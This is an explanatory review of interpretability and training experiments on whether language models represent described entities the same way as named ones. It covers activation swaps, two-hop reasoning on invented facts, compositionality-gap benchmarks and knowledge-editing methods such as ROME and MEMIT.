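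This test is closer to a comparison of names and descriptions than the spider swap is, because its probes come entirely from descriptions and implied clues. The described entity has a large representation, but the part that changes the answer is small and closely related to the words the model uses for that entity. The rest may still matter for tasks the test didn't include, or in ways that exchanging an average can't detect.

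Representations taken from names can be split in a similar way. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the hidden state after prompts of the form "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance in the resulting vectors. They then asked Claude to think of an item from a category such as sports and name it. Swapping in the J-lens part for a different item put that item among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

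Gurnee and colleagues don't report an experiment that combines the two, so the name and the description could still differ a great deal in the parts outside the J-lens. To check, a researcher could take the vector from "Tell me about China", insert it into a prompt that only describes another country, and test several questions.

### The same swap when the prompt names the entity

If names and descriptions share a representation, a swap that works on a described country should also work on a named one. The researchers tested this with prompts such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". They made the same swap between the J-lens vectors for "France" and "China" in each prompt, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent, so one inserted vector worked as the input for several different questions.

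The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions and 12 swaps per question in each category. Of the 192 swaps, 76 (40%) made the new answer the most likely, and 101 (53%) did so when the researchers doubled the strength. Results varied widely by category. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps worked for countries, some worked for months, few for animals, and none for number words.

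The two tests used different entities and questions, so the 40% and 70% results don't show that swaps work better on descriptions than on names. Within the named test, swaps worked best when the original entity's J-lens vector was strongly present before the intervention. They worked least well on number words. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or its representation of a small number may not match the vector for the word. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, but the new answer had often moved up the ranking, so some of these swaps were probably too weak.

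There may also be a real difference between names and descriptions. When the text contains "France", early layers can enrich the name with facts about the country, and later tokens can retrieve the capital from there. When the text contains only a description, the model has to find the country first. Anthropic states in its summary of the research that the J-lens representations are not involved in recalling simple facts, although they can be used for it, as the France swaps show.

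Another experiment gives this idea some support. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. The most severe version reduced accuracy on the two-hop prompts from almost perfect to almost zero, while scores on a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge hardly changed. But performance on TriviaQA, which asks open factual questions, also fell below that of an unaltered Haiku 4.5, so the number of hops alone does not determine which tasks suffer. Multiple-choice questions list the possible answers, which may reduce how much the model has to recall.

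Together, the two kinds of swap are fairly strong evidence for a shared representation of familiar countries. The vector associated with the word "China" can replace the representation of a country that the prompt describes or names. In both cases, later layers use the vector to find facts about China. Like the planned rhyme words in Claude 3.5 Haiku, this suggests that a model can represent what it has worked out in the same form as what it has read. The shared part may be small, but later computations use it.

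### Several questions about an unnamed language

A description should give access to many facts about its entity, so it helps to test the same swap with several questions. Gurnee and colleagues did this using passages that never named the language they were written in. For a Spanish passage, they exchanged the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" while Claude read the question. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. Its answer for the word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and its answer for the currency used before the euro changed from "Peseta" to "Franc".

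Across eight passages, the answers to such questions followed the swap in nearly every trial. But when the researchers asked Claude to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. The model must therefore have another representation of the language that the swap didn't change. Similarly, swapping an entity inferred from a description can succeed by replacing only what the model uses for a particular kind of question, even if other inferences about the entity remain.

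The role of a J-lens vector also changes from layer to layer. One prompt mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower without naming France. Removing the "France" vector between 38% and 54% of the network's depth barely affected Claude's ability to name the country. But when Claude had to name a country that the sentence did not describe, the same removal made it say "France" about five times as often. Removing the vector between 75% and 92% of the depth made "France" less likely in both tasks. These results, from 63 items, suggest that the model can infer a name from clues without the vector in the earlier layers, but needs it there to avoid the name.

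### Names of more than one token

The standard J-lens has one vector per token, so it works best for entities whose names are single tokens, such as "France" or "spider". Most personal names take more than one token, and the vector for the first token of "Tchaikovsky" doesn't represent the composer. All 50 prompts in the main swap test had single-token intermediates, so the test's success rates may not apply to descriptions of people.

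Gurnee and colleagues also developed a *template lens* for longer names. They had Claude write passages that lead up to a word but stop just before it. They averaged the hidden states at the ends of these passages, subtracted the average for other words, and adjusted for directions in which hidden states vary a lot anyway. The resulting vector can take the place of a J-lens vector in a swap.

One prompt described Tchaikovsky only by two of his ballets, *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, and the model correctly gave his nationality as "Russian". Replacing the Tchaikovsky vector with Beethoven's changed the answer to "German", and the reverse swap worked on a prompt about Beethoven. Exchanging the J-lens vectors of the first tokens of their names produced neither change. In a larger test with 112 pairs, 59 of them with longer names, the J-lens became much less successful as names got longer,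 while the template lens worked about equally well at every length.

This makes it likely that many failures with longer names come from the J-lens, not the model. But the template lens is weaker evidence that names and descriptions share a representation. A passage that leads up to "Tchaikovsky" without using his name will often describe him, so the vector may already combine his name with descriptions of him. The template lens also sometimes shows the final answer too early, which makes a hidden answer harder to rule out.

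### What a failed swap means

When a swap fails, the model may have used a shortcut, or it may have represented the entity in a direction that the J-lens misses, so the 30% failure rate in Sonnet 4.5 doesn't measure how often the model bypasses the described entity. To separate these explanations, a researcher could repeat the failed swaps with vectors taken from other descriptions and check whether the model still gives the original answer.

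Successful swaps show more about how a model uses a described entity than about how it finds one. Because the researchers changed every token position, the main results don't show whether the model identified the spider at "webs" or only at the end of the prompt. The J-lens treats a hidden state as a collection of separate concepts. It can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are present, but not how the model connects them or whether it marks the spider as the thing the phrase refers to. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they haven't worked out what causes a concept to take J-lens form.

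Independent testing matters because the 54% to 70% success rates come from Anthropic's own researchers and from models whose weights outsiders can't inspect. Gurnee and colleagues have released their code and prompts, and Neuronpedia hosts a version of the lens for open models. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes comments from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired much of the research. Their expertise is relevant to the comparison with the brain, but researchers would have to repeat the swaps on other models to learn how general the success rates are.

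## Models trained on invented facts

When a pretrained model correctly completes "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", nobody can check all of its training data to rule out a shortcut. Researchers avoid this problem by training models on invented facts. They can then decide which facts to include and how often, and whether an entity appears as the answer to one fact, the subject of another, or both. If a model combines two facts that never appear together in training, it can't have copied the result from a text.

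### Facts for training and questions for testing

Suppose researchers invent a song called "Glass Harbour", sung by Tomas Verrin, whose mother is Odile. They train a model on the first-hop fact "The singer of 'Glass Harbour' is Tomas Verrin" and the second-hop fact "The mother of Tomas Verrin is Odile". They then test it on the two-hop question "The mother of the singer of 'Glass Harbour' is", which they left out of the training data.

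Many experiments also train the model on some other two-hop questions, so that it learns what kind of answer they require. If Verrin also won an invented prize, one of these might be "The mother of the winner of the Aldous Prize is Odile". The fact about Verrin's mother is then "practised", because the model has seen it in a two-hop question as well as by itself, whereas an "unpractised" fact appears only by itself.

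Much of this design comes from Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*. Their small models memorised the training questions first and learned to answer new combinations of practised facts only after much longer training, a late improvement known as grokking. The models never learned to combine unpractised facts. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, grokking needs more than about 5.4 two-hop training questions per practised fact, whereas a well-known set of real two-hop questions has about 0.5. Abramov and colleagues (2025) added facts to that set until the ratio reached 6.25. Their model then learned to answer new combinations of practised facts, but not of unpractised ones.

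### Why knowing both facts is not enough

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* looks for the cause inside an eight-layer model. The researchers invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts about them, and used 95% of the facts in two-hop training questions. The 273,600 questions covered a little over a third of the possible combinations of these "practised" facts. After long training, the model correctly answered all the held-back questions that combined two practised facts, and over 80% of those in which only the second fact was practised. It answered almost none of those in which the second fact was unpractised, although it had learned both facts.

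The questions put the starting entity first, as in "Glass Harbour, singer, mother". With the logit lens, the researchers could read the described entity (here, Verrin) at "singer" by layer 5. From layer 6, the answer became more probable at "mother". Early in training, the answer could be read before Verrin could be read clearly, so the model had probably just memorised the training questions.

The researchers also tested whether different descriptions of an entity lead to the same representation. In the Verrin example, this meant replacing the layer-5 state for "the singer of 'Glass Harbour'" with the state for "the winner of the Aldous Prize". Early in training, the model seldom gave the right answer after this replacement. The success rate later rose as the two descriptions became interchangeable, at about the same time as accuracy on the held-back questions improved.

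The descriptions had not necessarily become interchangeable with his name. The researchers compared the described entity's state at layer 5 with the state at layer 1 when the model reads the entity's name. The cosine similarity between the two states averaged −0.003, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. This compares only two layers, but it fits the earlier evidence that small models can represent an entity differently depending on whether they have read its name or worked out which entity is meant.

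Models seem to fail on unpractised second hops because of where they store facts. When a model completes "Tomas Verrin, mother", the lower layers retrieve Odile, and the upper layers only convert that state into an output word. In the two-hop question, the lower layers only identify Verrin, so the upper layers have to retrieve his mother. To do this they need, in effect, a second copy of the fact, which they learn only from two-hop questions that require it.

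Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the token before it in layers 6 to 8, accuracy on single facts hardly changed, but accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero. In the second experiment, they trained the upper layers on the unpractised facts directly, using hidden states as input instead of names. This training included no new two-hop questions, yet the model became much better at the ones it had been failing.

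A looped model, which runs the same four layers twice, doesn't need the second copy. It answered 97% of the questions in which only the second hop was unpractised and 84% of those in which both hops were unpractised, though an appendix gives the second figure as about 60%. The similarity between the description's state and the name's early state rose from −0.003 to 0.81. With real facts from Wikidata, two looped models answered 62% and 66% of the questions that combined two unpractised facts.

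### A hundred thousand invented people

Practice matters just as much when the facts are in ordinary sentences. For *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with details such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on these biographies. The models recalled about 97% of single facts but correctly answered only about 1% of questions such as when someone's closest friend was born.

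The researchers added two-hop statements about part of this population to the pretraining text. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about three-quarters of these people and tested it on the rest. In the best of nine versions, it answered 76% of the two-hop questions correctly. For people who never appeared in a two-hop statement, accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% in every version. Karmim and colleagues think the added statements created associations specific to the people in them rather than a general ability to combine facts.

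The effect of the statements' wording surprised the researchers. Statements that left out the friend's name, as the test questions do, raised accuracy to 54%, while statements that included it left accuracy at 2%. Using both kinds together gave 68% in GPT-2, but in a Llama-style model it gave 58%, compared with 69% when only statements without the name were used. If this holds more widely, training a model on phrases like "the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder" may do little by itself to help it use the description when the name is missing.

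### Teaching a model that an entity is itself

*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* leaves two-hop questions out of training. Instead, it adds one example for every described entity, with the entity's name as both the input and the correct output. This identity bridge is meant to connect the two forms of the entity.

Models trained with the identity examples answered nearly all the held-back questions when the data had only one linking relation, but accuracy fell steadily as the number of linking relations rose to nine. The paper proves that, under some assumptions, a simplified model trained without the identity examples fails every held-back question. The benefit also seems to be limited to the entities in those examples. When the researchers kept only some of the identity examples, accuracy roughly matched the share they kept.

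The proposed explanation is that the model learns a shortcut. The simplified model gives each possible answer a score for every word in the prompt, adds up each answer's scores and picks the answer with the highest total. The scores below come from an example in the proof and leave out terms that become negligible when there are many entities.

| Word in the prompt | Score for Verrin | Score for Odile |
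|---|---|---|
| "Glass Harbour" | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tomas Verrin | 2 | 1 |
| singer of | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| mother of | −1 | 1 |

These scores give the right answer to every training example. For "Glass Harbour" with *singer of*, Verrin scores 1.5 and Odile scores 0. For Verrin with *mother of*, Verrin scores 1 and Odile scores 2. For Verrin alone, the identity example, Verrin scores 2 and Odile scores 1.

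The held-back question combines "Glass Harbour", *singer of* and *mother of*. The model answers correctly because Odile gets 1 and Verrin gets 0.5. But the two relations give every mother in the data 0.5, and Odile scores higher only because "Glass Harbour" adds another 0.5 for her, so the model has linked the song directly to the mother without going through the singer.

No training example asks for that extra 0.5. It appears because training favours weights that reuse the same pattern. The scores for "Glass Harbour" (1 and 0.5) are exactly half of those for Verrin (2 and 1), so one pattern serves for both. Training implicitly minimises a quantity called the nuclear norm, which is lower with the shortcut than without it:

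$$\left\lVert \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \right\rVert_* = 2.5, \qquad \left\lVert \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \right\rVert_* \approx 2.83$$

Without the identity example, training no longer requires Verrin's name to produce a high score for Verrin, so the shortcut saves nothing. The simplified model then answers the held-back question with "Tomas Verrin" instead of naming his mother.

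GPT-2 models showed a similar pattern of scores and a similar fall in accuracy on harder data, so they probably use the shortcut too. They did better when training started with very small weights or penalised large weights more heavily. With these changes, accuracy rose as the hidden state for the description moved towards the state for the name, which looks more like a real first hop.

The researchers also looked for the shortcut in pretrained models. They fine-tuned these on single facts from TwoHopFact, then prompted them without the linking relation, in effect asking where a novel was born instead of where its author was born. The author's birthplace became more probable, especially when the model had learned to answer the full two-hop question. They take this as evidence of a direct association between the novel and the city. But since a novel has no birthplace, a capable model might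 well interpret the prompt as referring to the author.

### The two-hop curse

A large pretrained model can also learn invented facts through fine-tuning, as Llama 3 8B Instruct did in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), first titled *The Two-Hop Curse*. The model couldn't combine two invented facts learned from separate documents without writing out the intermediate step. It sometimes could when only the first fact was invented, for example when an invented person works at a real bridge and the question asks which city the bridge is in. Balesni and colleagues found this surprising, because even if the model stores fine-tuned facts differently from pretrained ones, that wouldn't explain why it can combine one of each.

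Theory gives some support to the finding that models fail to combine two invented facts. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves that, for the simple model it analyses, learning A→B and B→C separately doesn't enable the model to go directly from A to C. The model may learn to do so if both steps appear in one training text.

Later work shows that the success with one invented fact is limited. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) repeated the test on 1,380 questions. Fine-tuning raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 8% to 17%, compared with 67% when the question named the real entity. The model could nearly always state the new fact, but it rarely connected the description to what it already knew about the entity.

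### Training a description to match a name

Shi argues that fine-tuning trains the model to output an entity's name but doesn't make the description produce the same state as the name does. To test this, Shi trained models on false facts about real things, such as that gelato comes from Portugal. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B still gave Rome as the capital of the country where gelato originated. In other cases, the models answered with the described entity itself, such as a country when asked for its head of state. The simplified identity-bridge model makes the same mistake when it has no identity examples.

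Shi's remedy adds a term to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(\text{description}) - e_t(\text{name}) \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(\text{name}) \rVert^2}$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at the end of a description such as "gelato's country of origin", at a chosen layer $t$. The target $e_t$ is the original model's state at the same layer for the input "This is about Portugal". The term is zero when the two states are identical. Another term penalizes changes to the hidden states for descriptions involving a few other subjects, such as another food's country of origin. Training includes no two-hop questions.

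Shi tested this on 213 questions with a false first hop and a true second hop.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, before fine-tuning | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| New facts, ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| New facts, description matched to name | 71% | 62% | 63% |

On the 1,380 questions about invented people, the same method raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 17% to 49%. Shi also tried other targets, with the rest of the method fixed. Accuracy on the 213 questions was only 22% to 23% when the target was the vector that the output layer uses to score the entity's name, and 25% to 27% when it was the name's input vector. This is the clearest evidence so far, in models of this size, that the difference between processing a name as input and preparing to output it matters for the second hop.

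Interventions without further training support the same conclusion. After ordinary fine-tuning, Shi replaced the description's state with the state for the new entity's name, and Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 21–28% to about 55%. In models trained with the new method, putting the old entity back into the description's state lowered accuracy from just over 50% to 12–31%. This would have had less effect on a direct shortcut from gelato to Lisbon.

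The results come from a single-author preprint. Its scoring is generous, counting an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the response to either of two wordings of the question. A stricter rule lowered accuracy to 50% for the matched Qwen2.5 model and 35% for the original facts, so the matched model still scored higher. The method also damaged other knowledge, leaving Qwen2.5 with only 66% of the related facts it had known, compared with 42% after ordinary fine-tuning.

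Shi trained the match deliberately, so the experiment shows that a model can use a description once the description's state resembles the name's, but not that pretraining produces such a match. Another test suggests that pretraining often produces it only partly. Shi used the same method to rewrite true facts that Qwen2.5 already knew, without adding any information. Accuracy on questions whose second hops were not part of this training rose from 75% to 89%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%.

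### From small models to large ones

Experiments on small models can show that something is possible or that a condition isn't sufficient. If a small model knows two facts and still can't combine them, then knowing both facts isn't enough, whatever larger models do. Small models are much less useful for predicting how often a large model will fail. The eight-layer model answered almost no questions with a second hop it hadn't practised, while the models in Shi's study combined about half of the original fact pairs.

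One likely reason is that natural text gives models a lot of practice. An article that mentions "the singer's mother" without repeating his name uses the fact about her as a second hop. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts in ordinary long texts can replace the two-hop statements they added. They found no improvement between models of 124 million and 774 million parameters, but even the larger model is tiny by current standards. *Identity Bridge* reports that versions of Olmo 2, an open language model, could reliably repeat the names of described entities, so large models may not need the identity examples that helped small ones so much.

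Invented facts also don't rule out every shortcut. The identity-bridge models learned to associate the song directly with the mother, although no training text connected the two.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, worked out how a three-layer model combines two statements and found signs of the same mechanism in large language models. But both statements were in the prompt, so the models didn't have to recall them. In the closest comparison for recalled facts, Shi inserted the name's state into a description one layer at a time. Inserting it in layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers raised second-hop accuracy from 6% to about 20%, but inserting it in the late layers no longer helped. This fits both the eight-layer model and Biran and colleagues' suggestion that the described entity often forms too late.

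## Asking by description for facts known by name

A simpler test requires only a model's answers, whereas decoding, swapping and retraining require access to its hidden states or weights. Researchers first check that the model can name the singer of "Superstition" and Stevie Wonder's mother when asked separately. They then check whether it can complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" without first writing the singer's name. To keep it from writing the singer's name first, they switch off its reasoning mode or keep its answers very short (Shi allowed ten tokens).

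The usual measure is the compositionality gap, which *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* credits to Press and colleagues:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{two-hop questions answered wrongly with both facts known}}{\text{all two-hop questions with both facts known}}$$

If a model can recall both facts for 200 questions and answers 110 of them correctly, the gap is 90/200, or 45%. Counting only these questions excludes errors caused by missing facts, but the remaining errors are not necessarily all failures of the second hop.

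### What right and wrong answers leave open

Suppose a model resolves a share $r$ of the descriptions, and for a share $u$ of those it goes on to use the entity to reach the right answer. Of all the other questions, it gets a share $g$ right in some other way. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = ru + (1 - ru)\,g$$

An accuracy of 50% could mean that the model resolves every description but uses the entity only half the time ($r = 1$, $u = 0.5$, $g = 0$). It could also resolve only half the descriptions and always use the entity ($r = 0.5$, $u = 1$, $g = 0$), or resolve none of them and get half the answers right through shortcuts ($r = 0$, $g = 0.5$). Asking more questions of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these three cases.

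Knowing that the model can answer the first hop by itself doesn't help much either in finding which hop failed. The model may be able to name the singer when his name comes next but fail to identify him in the middle of a longer prompt. Biran and colleagues could often decode the described entity from hidden states when the answer was wrong, so the error sometimes comes from the second hop, but they could tell only by examining the hidden states.

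A wrong answer may show which hop failed. "Katherine", the name of Michael Jackson's mother, would suggest that the model identified the wrong singer, while "Stevie Wonder" would suggest that it identified the right one but didn't complete the second hop. In Shi's experiments, between 25% and 56% of the errors after ordinary fine-tuning on a new first-hop fact were of the second kind, naming the intermediate entity. But fine-tuning had just trained the models to produce that name after that subject, so they may have repeated it without starting a second hop.

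A right answer is no easier to interpret than a wrong one, because the model may have used a shortcut or guessed an answer that is common for this kind of question, such as "United States" when asked for a country.

### Removing the shortcuts

In November 2024, Yang and colleagues published a stricter test. They give the example of a prompt that asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The described entity is the year 1984, but many texts mention both Johansson and the United States, so a model could answer without working out the year. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training text, as well as questions that a model could guess from part of the wording or from how common the answer is. The companies behind most large models don't publish their training data, so nobody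 can be sure that this removed every shortcut.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both long out of date, gave the right answer in only 7.6% and 8.4% of cases where they knew both facts. These averages conceal an enormous spread. Accuracy was over 80% when the described entity was a country and about 6% when it was a year. If the test had contained only these two kinds, at 80% and 6%, the share $w$ of questions about countries would follow from

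$$0.80\,w + 0.06\,(1 - w) = 0.076, \qquad \text{so } w \approx 0.02$$

With equal numbers of each kind, the same model would have scored 43%. An overall score therefore depends heavily on which descriptions the researchers chose, and a model with a low score can still be nearly perfect on some of them.

The other remedy is to test models on invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* treats a correct answer about such facts as definitive evidence of latent reasoning. This seems slightly too strong, because the small identity-bridge models formed a direct link between two entities that no training text had connected.

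### Large models in October 2026

The newest figures come from *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026), which tested three families of large open models: DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. It built its questions from Wikidata facts about popular entities, using 30 relations that have only one value, such as a film's director or a person's birth year. It kept 200 chains of each length from one to six hops. A two-hop example is "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" With reasoning switched off, the models correctly answered 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions for which they knew every fact.

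Detkov and colleagues also ran a version with the facts in the prompt. They gave every entity an invented name so that the models couldn't rely on memory, and added 16 decoy chains with the same relations. All three models answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of the three-hop questions correctly. A random choice among the 17 chains would have been right about 6% of the time.

The models can evidently understand a nested question and follow two links without writing out the intermediate step, so their difficulty with remembered facts must have another cause. One possible cause is that too few suitable layers remain after the model has identified the described entity. This should matter less when attention can fetch the second fact from the prompt. The comparison fits this explanation but doesn't test it, because the two versions also differ in other ways, including the names.

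Detkov and colleagues controlled for shortcuts less strictly than Yang and colleagues did. They removed chains in which Wikidata directly links two non-neighbouring entities, and chains in which an earlier entity's name contains a later one's. They didn't check whether the starting entity and the answer appear together in ordinary text. Wikidata doesn't link *Jaws* directly to 1946, but almost any article about Steven Spielberg mentions both. Some of the 37% to 64% may therefore come from association. They also didn't break the results down by type of described entity, so these averages could hide differences between types as large as those the older averages hid.

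For chains of four or more hops, accuracy from memory was at most 12%. If the best model had a 64% chance of success at each added hop, it would have answered about 26% of the four-hop questions ($0.64^3$), so longer chains seem to cause more difficulty than the added hops alone would explain. When the prompt stated the facts under their real names, the models answered 36% to 71% of the six-hop questions, compared with 4% to 29% under invented names and 2% to 6% from memory.

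Models sometimes fail even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. In a second test, Detkov and colleagues listed the connections of a random network of 50 to 60 points and asked for a point exactly two steps from a given one. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron succeeded only 9% to 40% of the time. But this task requires the model to rule out every direct neighbour, whereas "the director of *Jaws*" leads to one person.

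Much smaller models don't look very different at two hops. In Shi's tests with the original facts, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 answered 61% of the questions and the 7-billion version answered 54%, though the comparison is loose because Shi's scoring was generous.

### Changing a fact under its name

Researchers can also change a fact after training and check whether the change shows up when they ask by description. Suppose they edit a model's weights so that it answers "Margaret" instead of "Lula" when asked for Stevie Wonder's mother. No training text connects "Superstition" with a mother called Margaret, so the model has no learned shortcut from the song to the new answer. If the name and the description give access to the same stored fact, the model should also answer "Margaret" when asked for the mother of the singer of "Superstition".

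The test also needs a control with another singer. The mother of the singer of "Thriller" should still be Katherine.

| Mother of the singer of "Superstition" | Mother of the singer of "Thriller" | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Margaret | Katherine | The description gives access to the edited fact |
| Margaret | Margaret | The edit affects questions about mothers in general |
| Lula | Katherine | The model used a shortcut or another copy of the fact, or resolved the description after the edited layer |
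| Another name | Katherine | The edit disrupted the answer without replacing it |

Only the first row is good evidence of shared storage. The third row is compatible with either separate storage or a shared representation that forms too late for the edit to affect it.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, included this kind of test in their RippleEdits benchmark. In their example, an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, and the model must then name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. They kept only edits that had worked when they asked by name, and only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit.

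Cohen and colleagues compared three editing methods on GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. ROME and MEMIT change the weights of MLP layers thought to store the fact, and MEND uses a second network to turn a correction into weight changes. When asked by description, the model gave the new answer in 37.7% of cases after ROME, 39.1% after MEMIT and 13.6% after MEND. When they asked with another name for the same entity, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", accuracy was at least 86.8% for every model and method. Such an alias contains the original name, so it is a much easier test than a description.

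When questions described the edited entity instead of naming it, MEMIT scored lower for popular entities (21%) than for randomly sampled ones (50%). Models may store more copies of facts about famous people, or more shortcuts to those facts, and editing one copy would leave the others intact. The questions also differed between the two groups, which may explain some of the gap.

RippleEdits has no control like the question about "Thriller", so it doesn't check whether the same edit changes the model's answers about other people's siblings. Cohen and colleagues leave such checks to existing benchmarks. Some of the successes could therefore come from edits that also change facts they should have left alone.

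The failures are also hard to interpret. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 per model for several models, across all their question types. After ROME edits, the models gave the old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of these cases. More often they produced a wrong answer, unrelated text, or something like "unknown". If descriptions had their own untouched copies of the facts, the old answer should have been much more common. The edits seem to have interfered with answering these questions without giving the models a usable replacement.

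GPT-3 did far better when Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that", without changing the model's weights. When asked by description, it then gave the new answer in 66% to 91% of cases. It may have identified the founder of Paisley Park Records as the Prince in the prompt. But it could also have copied the only sibling mentioned there, and the benchmark has no question that would rule this out.

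### Which fact the edit changes

A second benchmark, *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), is often cited as evidence that edited facts don't carry over to descriptions. It gives the example of changing the British Prime Minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak and then asking who is married to the British Prime Minister. This edit changes whom the description refers to. The RippleEdits example instead changes a fact about the person described, so it tests more directly whether the model can use a description to retrieve what it knows under a name.

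MQuAKE mixes the two, because its edits can change any fact in a chain of two to four hops, and up to four facts at once. Before editing, GPT-J could recall every individual fact and answered 40.5% of the multi-hop questions. After editing with ROME, it recalled 88% of the new facts when asked directly but answered 7.4% of the multi-hop questions. With MEMIT, the figures were 96% and 7.0%. These results show that edits often fail to carry over to multi-hop questions, but not which hop is responsible.

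Letting the model reason in writing helped in some cases. For real changes of office-holder, Zhong and colleagues found that written reasoning raised the score of GPT-J edited with MEND from 16% to 38.2%, not far below the unedited model's 46.8%, also with written reasoning. GPT-J edited with ROME reached only 11.3%, so writing out the intermediate steps doesn't reliably make an edited fact usable.

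### Where the edit goes

ROME's formula explains how an edit can miss a description. ROME treats an MLP layer as a store in which a matrix $W$ turns a key (the pattern that stands for the subject) into a value. Let $k_*$ be the key at the last token of the name, and $v_*$ the value that makes the model give the new answer. ROME changes $W$ so that $k_*$ now produces $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the edited matrix $\hat W$ gives

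$$\hat W k = W k + \frac{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - W k_*)$$

Here $C$ describes how keys usually vary. The fraction is 1 for the name's own key and gets smaller as $k$ becomes less like it. In an invented example, $C$ is the identity matrix and the name's key is $(3, 4)$. An alias with the key $(3, 3)$ receives $21/25$, or 84%, of the change. A description with the key $(4, -2)$ receives $4/25$, or 16%, which may well be too little to alter the answer.

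The edit can therefore fail because the description's state doesn't yet resemble the name's at the edited layer. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested this by editing different layers of GPT-J, which has 28 layers. In one example, they change the Burj Khalifa's country from the UAE to Spain and ask which country the tallest building in the world is in. The table covers 359 questions of this type.

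| Edited layers | New fact, asked by name | New fact, asked by description | Described entity, asked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79.7% | 3.9% | 74.9% |
| 10 | 72.1% | 6.7% | 77.2% |
| 15 | 52.6% | 8.9% | 79.7% |
| 20 | 28.1% | 10.0% | 77.4% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 91.6% | 39.8% | 50.1% |

Edits at later layers worked better when the question described the entity, even though they worked worse when it named the entity. Dividing the accuracy on descriptions by the accuracy on names roughly corrects for this, and the ratio rises from 5% at layer 5 to 36% at layer 20. The pattern reversed when He and colleagues edited the first hop, for instance by making the Eiffel Tower the tallest building. Two-hop accuracy was 28.3% for edits at layer 5 and 3.3% for edits at layer 20. Both results fit the idea that the model identifies the described entity first and looks up facts about it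 in later layers.

The 39.8% in the last row probably includes some questions that the model got right without identifying the described entity, so it shouldn't be read as the share of descriptions that give access to the edited fact. With six copies of the edit, GPT-J named the described entity correctly half the time. In a separate test, it kept the original answers for similar subjects in 17% of cases, compared with 76.3% after an edit to layer 5 alone. The new answer had become so strong that the model probably gave it in many places where it didn't belong.

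Strong edits can also turn a successful computation into a wrong answer. After first-hop edits, GPT-J often named the described entity instead of the fact about it. When He and colleagues removed the described entity from the possible answers, the number of correct answers rose from 85 to 121 for edits at layer 5, but only from 121 to 125 for the unedited model. In these cases the right answer had ranked just below the top, so scoring only the top answer marked them as failures.

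### Precise edits and edits that spread

Newer models show a similar trade-off. Shi separated the two kinds of question in MQuAKE. Ordinary fine-tuning succeeded in 81% to 89% of cases when the fine-tuned fact was the second hop, so that the new object was the answer. By itself, this looks like strong evidence that models can access the same facts by description as by name.

But fine-tuning also damaged the same kind of fact about other subjects, and the three models kept only 26% to 42% of the ones they had known. An edit that changes so many answers could also change the answer to a question that describes the subject, even if the model doesn't work out what the description refers to. AlphaEdit, a relative of ROME designed to leave other knowledge alone, preserved 93% to 99% of the facts in Shi's checks. When a question described the subject of an edited fact instead of naming it, the models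 edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer in only 2% to 12% of cases.

Neither result settles whether the storage is shared. Fine-tuning may succeed because it changes too much, and AlphaEdit may fail because it writes to early MLP layers, before the model has resolved the description.

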